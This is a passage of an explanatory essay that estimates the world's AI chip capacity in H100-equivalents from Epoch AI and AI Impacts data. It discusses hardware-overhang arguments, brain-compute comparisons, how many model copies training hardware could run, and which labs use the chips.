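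The choice of 8-bit makes little difference for most chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. But the TPU v4 is no faster in 8-bit than in bf16, so it counts as 0.14 H100e, whereas it would count as 0.28 if the chips were compared in 16-bit formats.

An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, so 15 million H100e is roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s in that format, nearly four times AI Impacts' 2023 total. In FP32 it would be about 10^21 FLOP/s, a quarter of the 2023 total. The FP32 figure is probably too high, because NVIDIA's newer chips have improved much less in FP32 than in 8-bit.

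Adding up the quarterly estimates in a version of the database from 28 January 2026 shows how recent most of this capacity is:

| Year | Sold during the year (million H100e) | Total sold since 2022 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 11.2 | 18.1 |

*Sums of Epoch AI's median estimates, before the correction for Amazon. The last quarter of 2025 includes only part of NVIDIA's and Google's sales and none of AMD's.*

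In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total available capacity had grown by 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October it reported that new capacity had grown by 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI fitted both trends, including the one for total available capacity, to the capacity sold in each quarter rather than to the installed stock. The rates differ mainly because the first includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

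The stock itself has recently grown faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. On the figures in the table, the year began with a stock of about 7 million H100e. Sales of 2.7 times 5.3 million would add about 14 million, for a total of 21 million. If sales kept growing by 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth would gradually fall to the same rate. (The table exaggerates growth in the first years, because it starts from zero in 2022 and leaves out older chips.)

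Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales are slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Google's purchases have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching 2 million H100e. That is more than the whole database contains for 2022 and 2023. If industry-wide sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the world will have roughly 55 million H100e at the end of the year. This extrapolation from the January data could easily be off by several million.

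### Whether FLOP/s is the right measure

All of these counts measure how fast chips can do arithmetic, but other factors often limit how fast they can run AI models for users (inference). For each new piece of text a language model produces, the chips have to read a large part of its parameters from memory, and their arithmetic units may sit idle until the data arrives. Large models also need many chips that exchange data quickly.

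The H200 is an update of the H100 that differs mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Epoch AI counts each as one H100e, although the extra memory lets the H200 hold a larger model or serve more users at once.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li applied the index to the sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Inference capacity per unit of peak speed therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8.

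The index is for inference, so it does not show that FLOP/s is a poor measure of training capacity. For inference, however, converting AI Impacts' total into a single number format would still leave a large error, because most of the hardware it counts is in separate consumer devices. These have much less memory than data-center chips and no fast connections to one another.

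## What the total implies for hardware overhang and AI timelines

One reason to estimate the world's hardware is to judge whether there is a hardware overhang, meaning that much more hardware exists, or is for sale, than AI systems use. Capability could then jump when somebody puts the extra hardware to use. Writers apply the term to two arguments, one about running AI systems and one about training them.

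### Running copies and scaling up training

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The first powerful system would then probably be followed almost at once by many more. If the software were developed while the hardware to run it was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

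*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) applied the overhang argument to training. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. Jones therefore thought it plausible that a company would spend $1 billion to scale GPT-3 up by a factor of 100, and expected projects of that size within months.

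Jones also noted that hardware might run short. The GPUs needed for GPT-3 equaled about 1% of NVIDIA's data-center sales in one quarter, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold could exhaust the supply. Nine months later, Jones wrote that progress had fallen well short of these fears because convincing the people who controlled budgets was much harder than expected. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years after the post, using roughly 65 times as much computation as GPT-3.

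*Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) recommends that people avoid the term or define it each time they use it. When its author asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argues that this is not a useful concept, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. It prefers to define overhang as the extent to which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up.

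### How many brains the total could match

AI Impacts' 2016 page used its estimate of the world's hardware to calculate how many human-like minds that hardware could run. The estimates it knew of for the brain's computation ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. At the median, all the hardware of 2015 could have run 200–1,500 minds as efficient as human ones. The most favorable combination of estimates gave 50 million, which would have increased the world's population of minds by about 1%.

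A more careful estimate of the brain's computation appeared four years later. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and considered four methods:

- Estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- Take a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole.
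- Use the brain's energy consumption and the physical minimum energy for computation to find an upper limit.
- Use the amount of communication within the brain as evidence of its computing capacity.

Carlsmith gave the most weight to modeling the brain's mechanisms, which suggests that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are personal judgments, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

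Dividing AI Impacts' 2023 total by each of these figures gives the following numbers of brains:

| FLOP/s per brain | Where the figure comes from | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | 141 million | 398 million | 777 million |
| 3 × 10^13 | Lowest estimate in AI Impacts' range | 47 million | 133 million | 259 million |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith: probably enough | 1.4 million | 4.0 million | 7.8 million |
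| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's plausible range | 14,000 | 40,000 | 78,000 |
| 10^18 | Median of AI Impacts' estimates | 1,400 | 4,000 | 7,800 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith: under 10% chance that more is required | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 10^25 | Highest estimate in AI Impacts' range | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |

The brain estimate is far more uncertain than the hardware estimate. AI Impacts' upper bound for the hardware is 5.5 times its lower bound, while the top of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain is 10,000 times the bottom. Even leaving out all consumer hardware matters less than the uncertainty about the brain. NVIDIA's AI chips alone had about 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP16 in early 2023, equivalent to about a million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, compared with 4 million for all GPUs and TPUs.

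None of these numbers is a forecast of how many AI systems the hardware could run. Carlsmith assumed adequate memory and communication, which most of the laptops and game consoles in AI Impacts' total lack. The most efficient software for a task also may not work like a brain. Epoch AI's estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy was around 500 times higher than the roughly 100,000 it got by assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per worker.

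The number of brains is also a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, single machines passed that level long ago. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer had about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. The software was missing, and producing it by machine learning takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image but took 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

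### Copies on the training hardware

That gap between training and running supports a version of the overhang argument that does not depend on the world's total hardware. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post from April 2024, argues that if companies reach human-level AI with something like today's language models, the hardware used for training could run millions of copies at once.

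A rough calculation shows why. Training a language model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. Running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token. If training lasts T seconds and each copy handles r tokens per second, the number of copies that the same hardware can run is

(6ND / T) ÷ (2N × r) = 3D / (rT)

The size of a model cancels out when estimating how many copies of it its training hardware could run. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens in 5.5 million seconds, so the hardware could have run about 42,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens in the same time, it would be about 1.1 million copies. The real numbers could be considerably lower, because memory often limits how many copies a chip can run.

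The developer would already own or rent this hardware, so it would not have to take over other people's gaming cards. AI Impacts' total would matter only for how many more copies could run afterwards, and even then AI chips would probably supply most of the useful capacity.

Some people have argued that developing AI quickly is safer because it prevents a hardware overhang. They reason that if the smartest AI systems always need a large part of the world's hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this. It argues that a system using much of the world's hardware might quickly discover more efficient algorithms and chips, and that the end of a training run would free hardware for copies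 of the system anyway. It adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware.

The argument for speed also depends on the largest AI systems using a large share of the world's hardware, but in 2023 they used only a small part of it, even during training.

### PaLM's share of the world's hardware

AI Impacts considered it plausible that training PaLM had used about 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity. This figure compares the performance PaLM's chips actually achieved with the peak performance of all GPUs and TPUs. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, whose combined peak of 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s was about 0.04% of the total. That is also about 6% of AI Impacts' estimate for all TPUs, so PaLM took up a noticeable part of the hardware it could run on.

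The test is weak because a tenfold error in the total would not have made PaLM's share look implausible. By AI Impacts' method, the share would be 0.1% if the real total were ten times smaller and 0.001% if it were ten times larger.

### Whether $10 billion could buy 100 times GPT-4's computing

A month after AI Impacts published its total, Colbourn (2023) used it to argue that the world was already well into an overhang. In *AGI rising*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for the effective altruism movement), Colbourn wrote that only spending was stopping AI systems from becoming more powerful. Google and Microsoft were worth $1–2 trillion each, and $10 billion could buy about 100 times the computing used for GPT-4.

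Harlan Stewart, who had made the AI Impacts estimate, broadly agreed that companies could scale up greatly, but doubted that $10 billion would buy that much computing. Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. GPT-4 also seemed to be bigger than PaLM, so training with 100 times as much computing as GPT-4 might need more than 1% of the world's capacity for two months. Stewart thought the extra demand might raise the price of GPUs. Colbourn replied that 1% seemed well within reach for the biggest companies, and that Epoch AI had put GPT-4's cost at only $40 million. At that price, $10 billion would buy 250 times the computing used to train GPT-4.

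Later estimates of GPT-4's training compute make the required share much larger than 1%. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) describes a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP as about 1,000 times GPT-4, which implies about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. A run 100 times the size of GPT-4's, completed in 64 days, would need 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or 9% of AI Impacts' total.

Most of that total was graphics hardware unsuited to training large models. At 40% utilization, the run would need chips with a peak of 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 93% of Epoch AI's first estimate for all of NVIDIA's AI chips in early 2023. Epoch AI now estimates lower A100 sales, which would raise the share to 135%. If Google's TPUs had as much capacity as NVIDIA's chips, the run would still need about half of their combined capacity.

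A company with no chips would have needed to buy about 2.9 million A100s, which would cost $35 billion at $12,000 each. NVIDIA sold about 730,000 in all of 2022. But over a full year, the same run would need only about 510,000 A100s, costing $6 billion before servers and buildings. So Colbourn was roughly right about the money if the company was willing to wait, but the supply of chips was the obstacle to doing the run quickly.

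A comment under *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that forecasts should depend on how much hardware a lab uses and could use, not on the global supply. That is right for a training run that needs 1% of the supply, but once a run needs most of the world's AI chips, the global supply determines how much a lab could use.

Gaming hardware did make it easier to expand the supply of AI chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a newsletter article from May 2026, points out that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for games. They could move production to chips designed for AI. But the new chips still had to be manufactured, and the cards already in people's computers contributed little.

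### What happened to training runs

Training runs grew steadily instead of jumping. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites growth of four to five times a year in the computing used for the largest language models, although data on closed models is limited after early 2025. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three years. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in mid-2022, so the trend reaches 100 times GPT-4's training compute in the second half of 2025.

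Companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so it is hard to say exactly when one of them passed that mark. Dean estimated that OpenAI's main run of 2024 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 times as much as GPT-4, using 100,000 H100s for four months. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that xAI used 200,000 GPUs for Grok 4, which was released in 2025. If each was equivalent to an H100 and ran at 40% utilization, they would have needed more than nine months to perform 100 times GPT-4's computation.

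Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e by the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, that hardware could complete such a run in about 33 days. OpenAI could not have used all of it for the run, since about half of its computing in 2025 went to serving users. In 2024, most of what it spent on research and development went to experiments rather than final training runs.

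### How researchers use stock estimates now

Few writers seem to have used AI Impacts' total in their own arguments, and Stewart's comment is the clearest example of one that does. More recently, researchers have counted only AI chips and looked at who is using them.

Dean wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is automated within a few years. The forecast counts only chips at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, a threshold that the A100 just passes. In the forecast, the stock grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or 2.25 times a year. Dean got this rate by multiplying a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency by a 1.65-fold yearly increase in production. The supply of advanced packaging and fast memory would limit production.

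Dean's projection looks slightly low so far. It was 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 40 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and extrapolating from its sales data gives roughly 55 million for the end of 2026.

Dean also estimated how many copies of an AI system a leading company could run, without relying on a comparison to the brain. The calculation assumes a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored in four bits each, takes up 5 terabytes. After some memory is reserved for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain, which is enough to hold the working data of 440 copies. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. The company could also spread each model over ten chips and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

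In the forecast, the leading company runs about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed in late 2027, using 6% of its computing capacity. This estimate is much more speculative than the chip count because it assumes that AI research will by then have made models far smaller and more capable.

Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the chips are directly relevant to how fast a company could scale up training. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI converts this capacity into chips by assuming that each year's new capacity had the same mix of models as NVIDIA's sales a short time earlier, then dividing the power by what each model draws in a server. This gives 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.64 million from a separate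 estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
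| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

*The total of 16 million assumes that chips start operating three months after their sale. The last column and the sum are calculated from Epoch AI's medians.*

If chips take six months to start operating, the working stock falls to about 12 million H100e and the five developers' share rises to about half. Either way, a single developer could still grow several times larger by taking capacity from other users, but no longer a hundred times larger. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing capacity each year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the stock.

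Building the stock faster would be expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. It also reports that GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stewart had warned of this effect in 2023.
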